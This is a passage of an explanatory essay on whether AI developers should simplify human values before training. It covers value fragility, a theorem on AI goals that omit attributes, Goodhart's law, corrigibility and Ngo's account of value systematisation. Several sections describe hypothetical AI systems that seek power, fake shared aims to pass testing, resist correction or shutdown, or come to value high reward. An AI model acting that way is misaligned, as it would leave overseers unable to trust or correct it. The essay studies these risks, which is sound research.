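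The calculation treats all 1,024 combinations as equally likely. Someone who believes in many separate duties could reasonably reply that injuring people was never as likely to be right as wrong, which would reduce the simpler theory's advantage. Zhao grants that the argument depends on one's prior expectations and on how far one trusts intuitions. W. D. Ross had little reason to give up duties such as keeping promises for a simpler theory, because he thought they were self-evident. Michael Huemer has more reason to do so, because he thinks bias may have produced many intuitions.

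Without moral facts, Zhao argues, the other defences of simplicity are weak:

- Simple theories might be easier to use. But people make most everyday moral judgements without effort, while working out the consequences of every act is very hard. Ease of use also gives no way to decide how many judgements to sacrifice for it.
- It might be unfair to draw distinctions that no deeper principle explains, as when a slaveholder's intuitions depend on skin colour. But most people accept some unexplained distinctions, such as the one between killing and letting die, and even the simplest theory has to stop explaining somewhere.
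- Some people might just prefer tidy principles. But this wouldn't justify imposing those principles on others, any more than one person's wish to see a film justifies overruling friends who all want to go to the park.

The last point applies to developers who like tidy values more than the people whose judgements they collect.

Zhao counts a view as realist even if moral truths depend on people's minds, so developers can keep the argument by treating judgements as evidence of what a person really values and leaving the moral truth aside. Hanson similarly suggested that anyone who rejects moral facts could look for the components that people's wants have in common. One participant accepted this as a way of combining preferences but thought Hanson would have to stop calling the differences errors. That seems too strong, since someone can be wrong about her own values. In the same discussion,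 someone gave the example of a 14-year-old who decided that the one objective moral truth was "don't hurt other people", and suggested that he was wrong even by his own moral views.

This version needs a separate reason to expect a person's deeper values to be simple. Physicists have a long record of simple laws that turned out to be right, but nobody has a comparable record for what people value. If goods are plural, as Isaiah Berlin argued, that would be a reason to expect those deeper values to be complex.

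### Shared bias and very large networks

Simplifying values reduces the effect of random errors, because those errors point in different directions, but it does much less to reduce an error that many judgements share. If the first 2 cm of the gardener's ruler have broken off, every reading is 2 cm too high, and the line fitted to the readings is also 2 cm too high.

Hanson's framework allows for correlated errors. Suppose the woman's four verdicts on life-saving lies all come from one film she saw as a child, which had a 5% chance of misleading her. The verdicts then count as one piece of evidence, worth a factor of 19, and the flat ban beats the rule with the exception by about 50 to 1. But developers can make this correction only if they know about the film; otherwise they will count the verdicts as four separate pieces of evidence.

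In Kant's case the simple principle corrected the prejudice, but when a bias affects most of the data, simplifying can make it worse. In a society that kept slaves, most recorded judgements would have endorsed slavery. A few people might have felt that a runaway deserved help, but a rule fitted to the majority of verdicts would have discarded their correct judgements as noise. Beckstead's evidence from history is therefore a reason to distrust intuitions, but it does not guarantee that simpler values would be better.

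Very large neural networks give another reason to doubt the premise. In the classical account, error on new cases falls as a model gains parameters, then rises once it starts to fit noise. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the error can fall again as the model grows past the size needed to fit the training data exactly, a pattern they called double descent. Only one of the gardener's polynomials with ten parameters passes through all ten readings, but with 1,000 parameters a vast number of curves do, and training may produce a smooth one that bends sharply only around the bad readings.

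So a model can match every judgement, errors included, and still predict well. Simplicity may still play a part, because among the curves that fit, the training method seems to favour those that are simple in some sense other than having few parameters. This suggests that developers might not have to simplify the values themselves. A large network trained on the raw judgements could memorise the woman's favouritism towards her friend without extending it to other lies. However, the network's smoothing would be harder to inspect than a list of dropped judgements, and the evidence for double descent comes mainly from tests on new cases of the same kind as the training data.

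### New cases that follow a different pattern

The guarantee for the woman's rules has the same limit, because it assumes that new lies come from the same source as the 100 she judged. The ceiling of 29% does not apply to a lie told by an AI to a digital copy of a person. The plant whose growth slowed shows what can go wrong. The line was close to the truth throughout the ten days, so setting aside a few of those readings to test it might well have revealed no problem, but it was off by 20 cm on day 20.

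Participants in the discussion of *Nonparametric Ethics* disagreed about what to do far from the data. One pointed out that nearest neighbours can fill gaps between known cases but can't extend a trend. Averaging the gardener's last three readings predicts 27.7 cm for day 20, when the steady plant is 50 cm tall. Another replied that a line is arguably worse, because it makes strong assumptions where there is no data, and advised collecting relevant data instead of extrapolating whenever possible. A third mentioned Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose range of predictions widens with distance from the data. An AI that used something similar for values would become less certain as cases became stranger, and could ask for help instead of confidently applying a simple rule.

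Yudkowsky agreed that similarity isn't enough to predict what nobody has seen before. He thought such predictions require a model of the causes behind the observations. The gardener would do better by learning why plants stop growing than by comparing curves.

He drew a similar conclusion for AI. A participant asked whether, if Hanson was right, an AI that extrapolated human morality should discard most of what it had learnt about human psychology and end up with a few simple principles. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know in advance whether the result would be simple. An AI wouldn't make most of the errors people make in moral reasoning, and it could reject particular conclusions after working out why they were mistaken. Unlike smoothing, this kind of correction would remove the woman's verdict on her friend, because it came from favouritism, and keep her verdict on the daughter.

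People's extrapolations are not a perfect check on an AI's either. One participant cited research by Tom Griffiths and colleagues on how people extend a curve beyond the points they have seen. People extended straight lines almost perfectly, but drew exponential and quadratic curves too straight. If people extend their values in a similar way, they may approve of a rule that is too simple for unfamiliar cases because their own extrapolation is too simple as well.

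### Structure instead of simplicity

Another argument that an AI could extend human values to new situations doesn't require the values to be simple. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) starts from the fact that people care about far more than they ever show. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that this person would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health, rather than from anything the cousin has done about scorpions.

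On this view, people value many things because of what those things lead to. If o is an outcome, its value to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes she cares about

Here r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome is how much o changes that outcome's expected value, given her beliefs.

Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected value is −20 without the vaccine and −5 with it, so the vaccine's impact is +15. If she dislikes injections and rates the injection itself at −2, the vaccine is worth 13 to her. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth −2. An AI that knew these facts could predict her attitude to a vaccine not yet invented.

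The same reasoning covers unprecedented disasters. We can infer that people wouldn't want a wholly new kind of catastrophe, even if they have never shown how they feel about it, because it would destroy things they are known to value. De Font-Reaulx takes this as evidence that human values are less complex than AI researchers often assume. But he doesn't claim that they reduce to one principle, such as pleasure, and he criticises the usual practice of representing them as a single utility function. Such a function can represent that Miriam values both the vaccine and being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccine because she values being free of flu.

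This affects what form distilled values should take. If developers distilled the woman's verdicts into a ranking of lies, they would lose her reasons, which an AI may need in a new case. Suppose she excused the lie to the killer because it saved a life. An AI that knew this could infer that she would also approve of deceiving an armed drone, even though none of the 100 lies involved a machine. If she excused the daughter because the lie eased her mother's last hours, that verdict would follow from a concern about suffering that probably explains many of her other judgements, so it needn't be an arbitrary exception.

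Reasons can also be mistaken. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because he believes it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help him get cigarettes or act on what he would want if he knew the truth.

The formula also has to start from what a person values for its own sake, and it doesn't predict what that is. An AI could work out which events would cause something like pain in an imperfect copy of a human mind running on a computer, but it could not learn from the formula whether the woman would care about that pain for its own sake.

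## The argument that simplified values become brittle goals

Even if simpler values predict most of a person's judgements better, they may lack something she could not do without. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for this in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. One such experience might be wonderful, but most people would see little worth in a universe that contained nothing else.

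Yudkowsky gives two more examples of this. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but didn't care whether they were accurate, could spend eternity feeling that it had helped a friend without ever helping anyone. A mind with every human value except an interest in conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he admits he doesn't know whether this is possible. He has compared getting human values right to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person she wanted.

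Yudkowsky claims only that several omissions would do this much damage. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness first among the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. He calls making such a list a fool's errand, because people don't notice most of the small adjustments that shape their moral ideas. Developers who distil values can't avoid this problem, since whenever they drop a value they are betting that it doesn't belong on the list.

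Simplifying a value can be as bad as leaving it out. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, summarises Yudkowsky's point that boredom is more complicated than it sounds. People want to get bored of replaying one level of a video game but not of breathing, and recolouring the pixels doesn't make it a new game. An AI trained to "avoid repetition" might count a million recoloured copies of one experience as variety.

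Yudkowsky argues that a clever AI need not develop human-like boredom by itself, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. A machine that wanted the best possible meals would try restaurants until another trial was unlikely to be worthwhile, and would then eat at its favourite forever. People go on wanting something new even when novelty is no longer useful. He thinks this desire is an accident of human evolution that most possible minds would lack.

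A reader of the essay objected with the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue judged positions by a formula with 8,000 parts, but anyone who lost the formula could work out a new one from the aim of winning at chess. The reader thought human values were similar details that serve some simpler target. Another reader replied that if Deep Blue had loved the 8,000 parts for their own sake, losing them would be a disaster for it no matter how many games it won.

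Developers could use this distinction to decide what to drop, by asking the woman whether she would still care about something if it served no further purpose. She probably locks her door only to keep out burglars, so an AI that knows she fears burglary doesn't need a separate value for locked doors. But she would probably object to reliving the same day forever, even if it were guaranteed to be safe.

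### A village with ten hectares

Developers can make a goal brittle by leaving out a value, giving a value the wrong weight, or removing something that limited another value.

Suppose a village has ten hectares of land to divide between crops and a reservoir. With x hectares of crops and y of reservoir, the value of the result to the villagers is

ln x + ln y, where x + y = 10

Because of the logarithms, each extra hectare of crops or reservoir adds less value than the one before, and the value falls without limit as either approaches zero. This reflects people's need for both food and water. The village begins with two hectares of crops. An AI whose goal counts only crops then starts to drain the reservoir.

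| Crops (x) | Reservoir (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The villagers become better off as the AI plants the first three hectares. By the eighth, they are back where they began, and each further hectare leaves them worse off. Developers who tested the AI only up to five hectares would have found the villagers better off than at the start.

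A wrong weight does less damage here. If the AI counts both goods but gives crops a weight of 0.6 and the reservoir 0.4, it plants six hectares, and the true value is 3.18, close to the best possible. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it plants nine, and the true value is 2.20. This is worse than doing nothing, but the villagers still have water. The AI stops before planting all ten hectares because its goal still includes the diminishing returns. If developers had simplified the goal to 0.6x + 0.4y, each hectare of crops would add more than the reservoir lost, and the AI would plant all ten.

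The values that developers keep can become dangerous when they remove the values that compete with them. For example, a woman may think people should know the truth, but her sympathy stops her from telling a dying man that his children are fighting over his will. Her belief in telling the truth never needed a limit of its own because her sympathy limited it. If developers train an AI on that belief and leave out the sympathy, nothing limits the AI's truth-telling.

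Simplified values can become brittle goals even when nobody values what was removed. Imagine a man who wants revenge on a colleague but is too timid to take it. He regards his timidity as a flaw, and developers drop it when they simplify his values because it conflicts with almost everything else he wants. They keep his desire for revenge, which he has never regretted because he has never acted on it. An AI that acted for him would then take revenge, though he never would have.

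### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that the village's problem is a general one. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world. More of any attribute is better, and small changes in the attributes make only small differences to her utility.
- Resources are limited, so an AI can't raise every attribute forever.
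- The AI's goal depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. It always favours more of each attribute that it counts.
- The AI goes on improving its score until it gets as close as it can to the highest possible one.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.

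For any level of utility, however low, the AI will eventually push the person's utility down to that level or below it if an attribute that the AI doesn't count can fall far enough.

The proof starts with the state that scores highest on the AI's goal among all those the person would find acceptable. From there, the AI can slightly lower an attribute its goal doesn't count, which leaves its score unchanged, and use the freed resources to raise one that it does count. The new state scores higher, so it can't be acceptable. An AI that pursues its score to the limit must therefore end up in an unacceptable state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that, conversely, if the compactness condition fails, an AI could pursue some incomplete goal to the limit without this result.

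The village satisfies the assumptions if we measure the crops and the reservoir by their logarithms. More generally, diminishing returns or rising costs, both common in real life, tend to produce the compactness condition.

The size of the loss depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, a system recommends content to users, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that counts only revenue and engagement would end up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, which is a serious but limited loss. In the published simulation, total value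 rose at first and later fell below its starting level, no matter which two attributes the goal counted.

The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) covers an AI that optimises forever without anyone interrupting it. The review page from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, records a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

### Goodhart's law and the extremes

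The theorem is a precise version of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the claim that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If a hospital rewards surgeons for their patients' survival rates, some will refuse the sickest patients. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways this happens. In one, which they call extremal, a measure may track what people want under ordinary conditions but stop tracking it when someone pushes the measure to a level nobody has seen before.

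The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied a similar idea to ethics in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). He starts with happiness, which he sees as a mixture of things that usually go together, such as positive emotions and a good quality of life. People learn the word from ordinary cases, where it hardly matters which part they attend to. One person may therefore come to use "happiness" for positive emotions and another for quality of life, and they won't notice the difference until they meet a case that has one without the other.

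Alexander thinks moral theories are like this. They all come from the same ordinary cases, so they mostly agree about those cases, but they have incompatible implications in extreme ones. Three simple rules show the pattern:

| | Feed a hungry neighbour | Turn all matter into nervous tissue that feels euphoria | Alter people's brains so that they want only what they already have |
|---|---|---|---|
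| Maximise pleasure | Yes | Yes | Only if they would enjoy life more |
| Satisfy as many wants as possible | Yes | No, since hardly anyone wants it | Yes |
| Help people, but only with their consent | Yes | No | No |

Imperfect correlation alone would cause a milder divergence. If two measures correlate at 0.9, the top scorer out of 1,000 on one will average 2.9 standard deviations above the mean on the other, compared with 3.2 for the top scorer on that measure. Someone who chose by the wrong measure would still get a person who scores nearly as high. The moral rules diverge much further because the correlation breaks down. Pleasure and getting what one wants go together because of how human lives normally work, and a drug or a brain operation can separate them. One of Alexander's readers noted that his examples depend on modern technology and suggested that the essay was really about the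 world since 1800.

This is a difficulty for values regularisation. Developers who test distilled rules on ordinary verdicts may find that several fit equally well, as the gardener's line and quadratic did over the first ten days. The choice among those rules will matter most where the developers have the least evidence. They could keep all the rules that fit and let the AI act on its own only where those rules agree. But an AI trained on raw verdicts also has to extrapolate from the same ordinary cases, and it may do so by a rule that nobody has written down.

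*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* disputes the premise that the ingredients of happiness normally go together. It argues that the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity for an important goal, so meaning and positive emotion conflict in ordinary life as well as at the extremes. It overstates the case by calling them perfectly negatively correlated, since losing a job one loves can reduce both. But if they often conflict, developers can learn from everyday choices how people trade one off against the other.

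### Tiny chances of vast value

Some simple theories go wrong because of how they treat probability. The usual rule is to maximise expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to keep his word, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet under this rule. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if tiny chances of vast value can outweigh everything else.

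*The train to crazy town* describes a related case from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Pressing a button has a 51% chance of creating a new world and doubling the total value in existence, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. The expected value of pressing it is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the present value, so the rule favours pressing. The same reasoning applies each time the button is offered. After ten presses, there is a 0.12% chance that anything still exists, but it would be 1,024 times as valuable, so the expected value is 1.22 times the original. Sam Atis accepts several other unwelcome conclusions of this style of reasoning but balks at examples like this one.

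Few everyday choices involve such odds, so the rule could fit thousands of ordinary verdicts and still recommend pressing the button. One blogger proposes fitting the exceptions too, arguing that some cases are important enough to justify a less simple theory. The rule could be to maximise expected value except when a stranger makes wild promises. Some ethical theories already have this form. Threshold deontology, for instance, forbids acts such as killing an innocent person unless the stakes are high enough.

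One drawback of the proposal is that rejecting fanaticism means giving up at least one attractive condition on preferences, such as independence or continuity. The blogger also admits that people may choose the weights arbitrarily, but thinks philosophers already do this without acknowledging it. A commenter asked for a concrete decision that the method would change, and doubted that anyone could draw a smooth curve through cases with finite values and cases with infinite ones. The blogger answered that the curve measures how strong each intuition is, not the amount of value at stake.

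Another weakness of giving an AI a list of exceptions is that the list covers only the cases someone thought of. An AI that refuses all deals with muggers might still stake everything on a physical theory that has one chance in a trillion of being true. A more general exception could make it ignore every probability below one in a million, but the chance of dying on one short drive is lower than that, so the AI would see no reason for anyone to wear a seat belt.

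### Stopping or correcting the AI

In the village, people are no worse off than before if the AI stops anywhere between two and eight hectares of crops. The harm comes from pursuing the goal too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to prevent this.

The AI could leave every uncounted attribute as it found it, so that any gain in its score would be a real gain. But the village has no spare land, so an AI that had to leave the reservoir alone couldn't plant anything. The method works better when the goal counts at least two attributes that the AI can trade off against each other. It also requires the AI to avoid disturbing a long and unknown list of things, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

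Alternatively, people could change the AI's goal at regular intervals. In the worst case this fails, because the AI could ruin an uncounted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacted, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI uses all the resources it takes from an uncounted attribute to raise a counted one. People can then guarantee an improvement by having the goal count whichever attribute currently gains the most value per extra unit of resources. In the village, this gain is 1/x for crops and 1/y for the reservoir. At the start the figures are 0.5 and 0.125, so the goal should count only crops for now. At five hectares both are 0.2, and people should stop the AI.

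The guarantee holds only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere when they change its goal. Combining the two methods does better still and, in the model, leads to the best possible state.

So a very simple goal can be safe as a temporary instruction. But the people who correct it need to know more about their values than the goal contains, or they won't notice when the reservoir is running low. If developers threw away the raw verdicts after distilling them, they would lose one of the best ways to notice.

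### Whether a safe AI needs exactly the right values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of the fragility argument in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He grants that if an AI optimises extremely hard for long-term goals that aren't exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to people. He replies that developers shouldn't build such an AI, which Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign", an AI that people would trust to run the future without accepting correction from anyone. Carlsmith wants AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to resist shutdown, seize power or otherwise go rogue.

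Such a refusal concerns actions rather than long-term results. An honest cashier won't steal from the till even for a good cause, so the money is safe with her even if her ideas about improving the world are foolish. Carlsmith thinks an AI's motives can likewise be strange in many ways as long as it behaves safely in every dangerous situation it meets. He compares it to an image classifier that can be fooled by a doctored picture no human would misread, but may still be reliable enough for real use. He has also pointed out that nobody has an argument for the fragility of obedience to match the one for the fragility of value. Such an argument would have to show that an AI with slightly wrong motives will refuse correction.

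Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI developer Anthropic when he published the essay, acknowledges that his reply has limits. An AI with some long-term goals may look for the nearest strategy that its prohibitions don't cover. It may also pretend to share its developers' aims, or its good behaviour may not extend to the first situation where a mistake would be fatal. He thinks that if AI systems are smarter than people and have alien motives, relying on them to turn down power is extremely dangerous.

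If Carlsmith is right, simplified values are less dangerous than the fragility argument suggests, but also less necessary, since an AI that follows instructions can leave more decisions about unfamiliar situations to people. His worry that alien motives are hard to predict is one point in favour of simplification, because people could more easily predict an AI that acted on a short list of values they had read.

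### Gaps in unsimplified values

An AI trained on raw judgements would also have an incomplete goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard a complete specification of human preferences as impractical, if not impossible, and their theorem applies to any incomplete goal. An AI trained on the woman's 100 verdicts on lying would learn nothing about her views on privacy. In the limit, the theorem's conclusion is the same for a goal that lacks one attribute out of 1,000 as for a goal that lacks 999.

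Before that limit, the number of omissions matters a great deal. Suppose a person values ten goods, has one unit of each, and measures her total value by adding up their natural logarithms, so her total starts at zero. An AI takes 90% of every good that its goal omits and shares it equally among the goods that the goal includes. Her total falls to −1.4 if the goal omits one good, −8.3 if it omits five, and −15.4 if it omits eight. Supporters of values regularisation therefore can't argue that a few more omissions make no difference because some are inevitable.

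Defenders of simplification can argue that its omissions are easier to find, because some procedures for distilling values produce a list of the judgements they dropped, while training on raw verdicts doesn't.

The fragility argument may also be too broad, because it could apply to unsimplified values. If small differences in values are enough to ruin an optimised future, then a future optimised for the woman's complete values could be worthless to her neighbour. Carlsmith has written about whether people should worry about each other in this way, and one reader of *Value is Fragile* expected that even a future built on human morality might horrify him. On this view, the danger comes from letting any single set of values control everything, whether or not those values have been simplified.

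### Removing errors

None of these arguments justifies keeping mistakes. The patient who refused an operation because of the surgeon's wording loses nothing she cares about if developers discard her refusal. In terms of the theorem, the goal still includes the same attributes but measures them more accurately.

Errors in an AI's scores do more harm when the AI searches hard for a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. Suppose an AI chooses among 1,000 actions. Their true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in the AI's scores. The top score will be about 4.6, but on average half of it is error, so the chosen action has a true value of about 2.3. Without the errors, the AI would have found an action with a true value of 3.2.

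In this example the AI still does better by searching more. With a million actions to choose from, it would pick one worth about 3.4. In the village, though, searching harder for ways to plant crops ends in disaster. So keeping some random errors may do less harm than mistaking a real value for an error and removing it. The case for keeping them is weaker if huge errors are much more common than on a bell curve, because a harder search will mostly find errors. A single careless verdict in favour of something terrible could also do great harm, since an AI looking for high scores might act on it.

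Removing a verdict is safest when developers know what caused it, as with the patient's refusal. If they have to guess, as with the woman's verdict on her friend's lie, the harm from a wrong guess depends on how far the AI pursues its goal before anyone can correct it.

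## How an AI might change or extend the values it was given

An AI may not keep the values its developers train into it, however carefully they distilled those values. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes one way an AI might change them, in which simpler and broader values absorb the earlier ones. Ngo thinks this process, value systematisation, is the most plausible way for an advanced AI to acquire large-scale goals that would give it a reason to seize power.

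Ngo compares simplifying values to the way physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. A new physical theory still has to match the data, but a new value has no data to match. He thinks that what limits simplification instead is an agent's reluctance to give up the values and goals it already has, which he calls conservatism. An agent that cares far more about simplicity than about conservatism may become a utilitarian. A more conservative one might extend its concern for family and friends to strangers, or turn many separate objections to harming nature into environmentalism.

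Values regularisation makes a similar trade-off, but it measures the loss against what people judged, whereas the AI would measure it against whatever values it currently has. Suppose each round of simplification changes the AI's verdict on five lies in 100. Each round would look minor to the AI, but after ten rounds its verdicts could differ from its original ones on as many as 50 of the 100 lies.

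### How training could simplify values

Ngo suggests several sources of conservatism. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network in many small steps, so its values normally change slowly. A network's first layers can be harder to change than later ones, which may protect any core values stored in those first layers. Developers might also add conservatism deliberately, because a model whose core often changes will be unreliable.

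Other features of training favour simplicity. Neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and weight decay strengthens this tendency. One result is grokking, in which a network that has stopped improving on its training data gets much better at new cases if training continues. Ngo's shortest summary of his idea is "grokking values". An AI's reasoning could also simplify its values. If developers reward it for accurately describing its intentions before each task, it may come to favour intentions that it can explain and justify quickly. It might also work out which new values would best summarise its old ones, and further training might then build its conclusion into the network.

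This bias towards simplicity may not favour the values developers want. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the bias makes "acting smart" likely to extend to new cases, but does much less to help alignment with human values extend to them.

Ngo doubts that an AI would simplify its values until it wanted only to fill the universe with some meaningless molecular shape. He thinks an AI that already has the concepts to understand people may find "maximise human flourishing" almost as simple as the molecular goal. He also expects early AI systems to be more conservative than people, since they have more room to store complicated values and their earlier selves would find the molecular goal alien. The ten rounds of simplification weaken that last argument, because no single round has to seem alien.

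### Where simplification could lead

Ngo expects early systems to learn a mixture of values. People generally want some of these, such as honesty and obedience, and want others only in some contexts, such as curiosity. They never want an AI to stockpile resources for itself or to appear more trustworthy than it is, but they may reward it for doing so by mistake. At first the mixture would be fairly safe, because seizing power would conflict with many of these values. The danger is that a simpler value takes over:

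| Earlier values | Simpler value that might replace them |
|---|---|
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in an idealised setting |
| Emotional connection with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
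| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |

Ngo counts two of his examples as helpful, presumably those in the first two rows. He expects "getting high reward" to be unstable, because it has no clear meaning once training stops. An AI with this value would probably move on to goals in the outside world.

An AI could go wrong this way even if it started with good values. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its results, and starts lying whenever it is useful. An AI that made the same change might keep telling the truth for a long time, because lying would get it into trouble. Or it might not make the change until it faced a new situation. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning it. Testers who examined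 the AI before the change would find no hidden plan, because it wouldn't have one yet.

### Values that become narrower

Simplification can also narrow a value, which Ngo calls value concretisation. Suppose an AI has learnt to value acquiring resources, and developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. A goal of acquiring money would earn just as much reward, so if that goal is simpler, the AI may lose the broader value.

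Unifying some values can make it easier to drop others. If an AI brings nine of its ten values under one broad value, the tenth accounts for much of the remaining complexity, so dropping it becomes an easy way to simplify further.

Further training could undo careful distillation. Suppose developers train an AI on "do not lie, except to save a life", then train it further on customer service conversations in which no lie would save anyone. The exception adds complexity without improving the fit to the new data, so minimising misfit + λ × complexity favours a flat ban on lying for any λ above zero. Developers could reduce the risk by including some life-saving lies at every stage of training, but they would have to do this for every exception they wanted to keep.

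Ngo also sees a possible benefit in concretisation. An AI that behaves well only to serve a hidden goal has to represent that goal as well as the good behaviour. If the goal rarely affects what the AI does, training may remove the goal and leave an AI that values good behaviour for its own sake.

### Why an agent would replace its values

Ngo accepts that systematisation is a very speculative idea, and one commenter on his post asked why it would happen at all. The commenter argued that an agent that cares about X, Y and Z for their own sake has no reason to care about a simpler value W just because it notices that W would generate all three. It might use W as a shortcut for quick decisions, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. The commenter also doubted that training would produce systematisation, because the clearest human examples come from people doing moral philosophy,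 and people don't learn the way neural networks do.

The commenter's own explanation was that agents translate their values when they think on a larger scale. Someone who loves Alice and Bob might try to improve the economy because Alice and Bob live in it. An ideal agent would always remember that the economy is only a means of helping them, but people forget and start to value the economy for its own sake.

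Ngo replied that X, Y and Z often don't determine what to do. Someone with two moral rules may have no way to decide what to do when the rules conflict, and may not know what counts as lying. That person can keep the rules and accept that they are undefined in many cases, or adopt a simpler value and accept that the rules may change a lot. He thought a highly capable mind would notice where its thinking made no sense and correct it.

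The commenter pointed out that people with conflicting rules still choose between their options, as if each rule gave every option a score and they added up the scores. Ngo answered that this leaves the problem unsolved, because the rules don't supply the scores. Suppose honesty gives the daughter's lie to her dying mother a score of −10. If kindness gives it 9, she should tell the truth, and if kindness gives it 11, she should lie. Her past decisions may be consistent with either number.

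Another reader asked why an agent wouldn't follow whichever value felt stronger at the time, as people constantly do. An agent can act this way without a general procedure. It could also settle conflicts by adding exceptions. One participant compared moral skill to chess, where experts' rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions as the experts improve. So even if Ngo is right that a capable agent will want to fill the gaps in its values, it doesn't have to fill them with something simple.

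His argument is more convincing for agents that value simplicity itself, and he thinks most agents value it strongly. The commenter replied that this preference would have to be strong enough to override the values being simplified, and that the simplest set of values is an empty one. Nobody in the discussion had measured how strong this preference is in an AI.

An agent might also simplify its values to save computation. The commenter suggested that it could delete a value that the others always outweigh, since this wouldn't change any decision. But a value that has always lost so far may matter later. Suppose honesty has outweighed sympathy every time, so the AI deletes sympathy. If it then has to choose between two true answers, one gentle and one cruel, it has no reason left to prefer the gentle one.

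### Simplifying before the AI does

If Ngo is right, an AI trained on tangled values may simplify them itself later, perhaps in an unfamiliar situation, and people might not find out what it had chosen. Simplifying the values before training would let people choose and inspect the result, and would leave the AI with fewer conflicts to resolve. Some conflicts would remain, since "do not lie, except to save a life" doesn't settle whether to lie to save someone's leg.

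However, the same theory gives a reason not to simplify. Ngo fears broad values because they give an agent reasons to seek power, and developers who simplify an AI's values might give it a broad value from the start. Reducing its values to one would also remove the competing values that he expects to restrain early systems.

The danger depends on a value's scope as well as its simplicity. "Do not lie, except to save a life" is short and restricts only what the AI itself says. "Minimise the number of lies in the world" is about as short, but would give the AI a reason to control everyone's conversations. Ngo's definition of systematisation includes both simplicity and breadth, but developers could aim for simplicity alone by writing distilled values as limits on the AI's own conduct. The AI might still broaden them later, especially if two limits conflicted.

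### Extending concepts to new cases

Developers could instead teach an AI to extend its values when a new case arises, which Stuart Armstrong calls concept extrapolation. In his interview with AXRP, he explains that an agent defines its goals with concepts from its current picture of the world, and that those concepts can break down when the picture changes. He calls this model splintering. Sometimes an old concept has one clear successor, and sometimes it has several. Temperature, for example, has led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warmth feels.

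Suppose developers reward an AI for videos of happy people. Armstrong points out that the explanation that best fits this training is that the developers want videos, and an AI acting on that explanation might fill the universe with them. The explanation that the developers want people to be happy fits slightly less well, but far better than one involving share prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong strongly believes, though he hasn't proved it, that an AI with a good picture of the world could find the explanation about real people fairly easily. Developers could then rule out the one about videos.

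Choosing only the best-scoring explanation would fail here. Armstrong's method has the AI produce several candidates once features that used to occur together no longer do. This could produce far too many. In his example, each image shows either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a program could use any curve of either digit to tell the images apart. New images without labels narrow the choice. If some show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits.

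Values regularisation would settle on one candidate set of values before training, while concept extrapolation keeps several until they give different answers in a new case. Keeping several preserves more of what people value, but it requires the AI to notice the new case and someone to choose correctly. Armstrong's favourite example of success is the claim that all men are created equal, which people eventually extended to votes for women. He doesn't think human values have a true essence that an AI could discover, so he sees no theoretical guarantee that extrapolation will succeed or fail.

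### The 2026 sequence on value generalisation

Armstrong developed these ideas into a research proposal in a 2026 sequence of posts, *Value Generalisation Program*. He uses "value generalisation" to mean the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor AI have met before. He argues that most familiar alignment failures are failures to do this.

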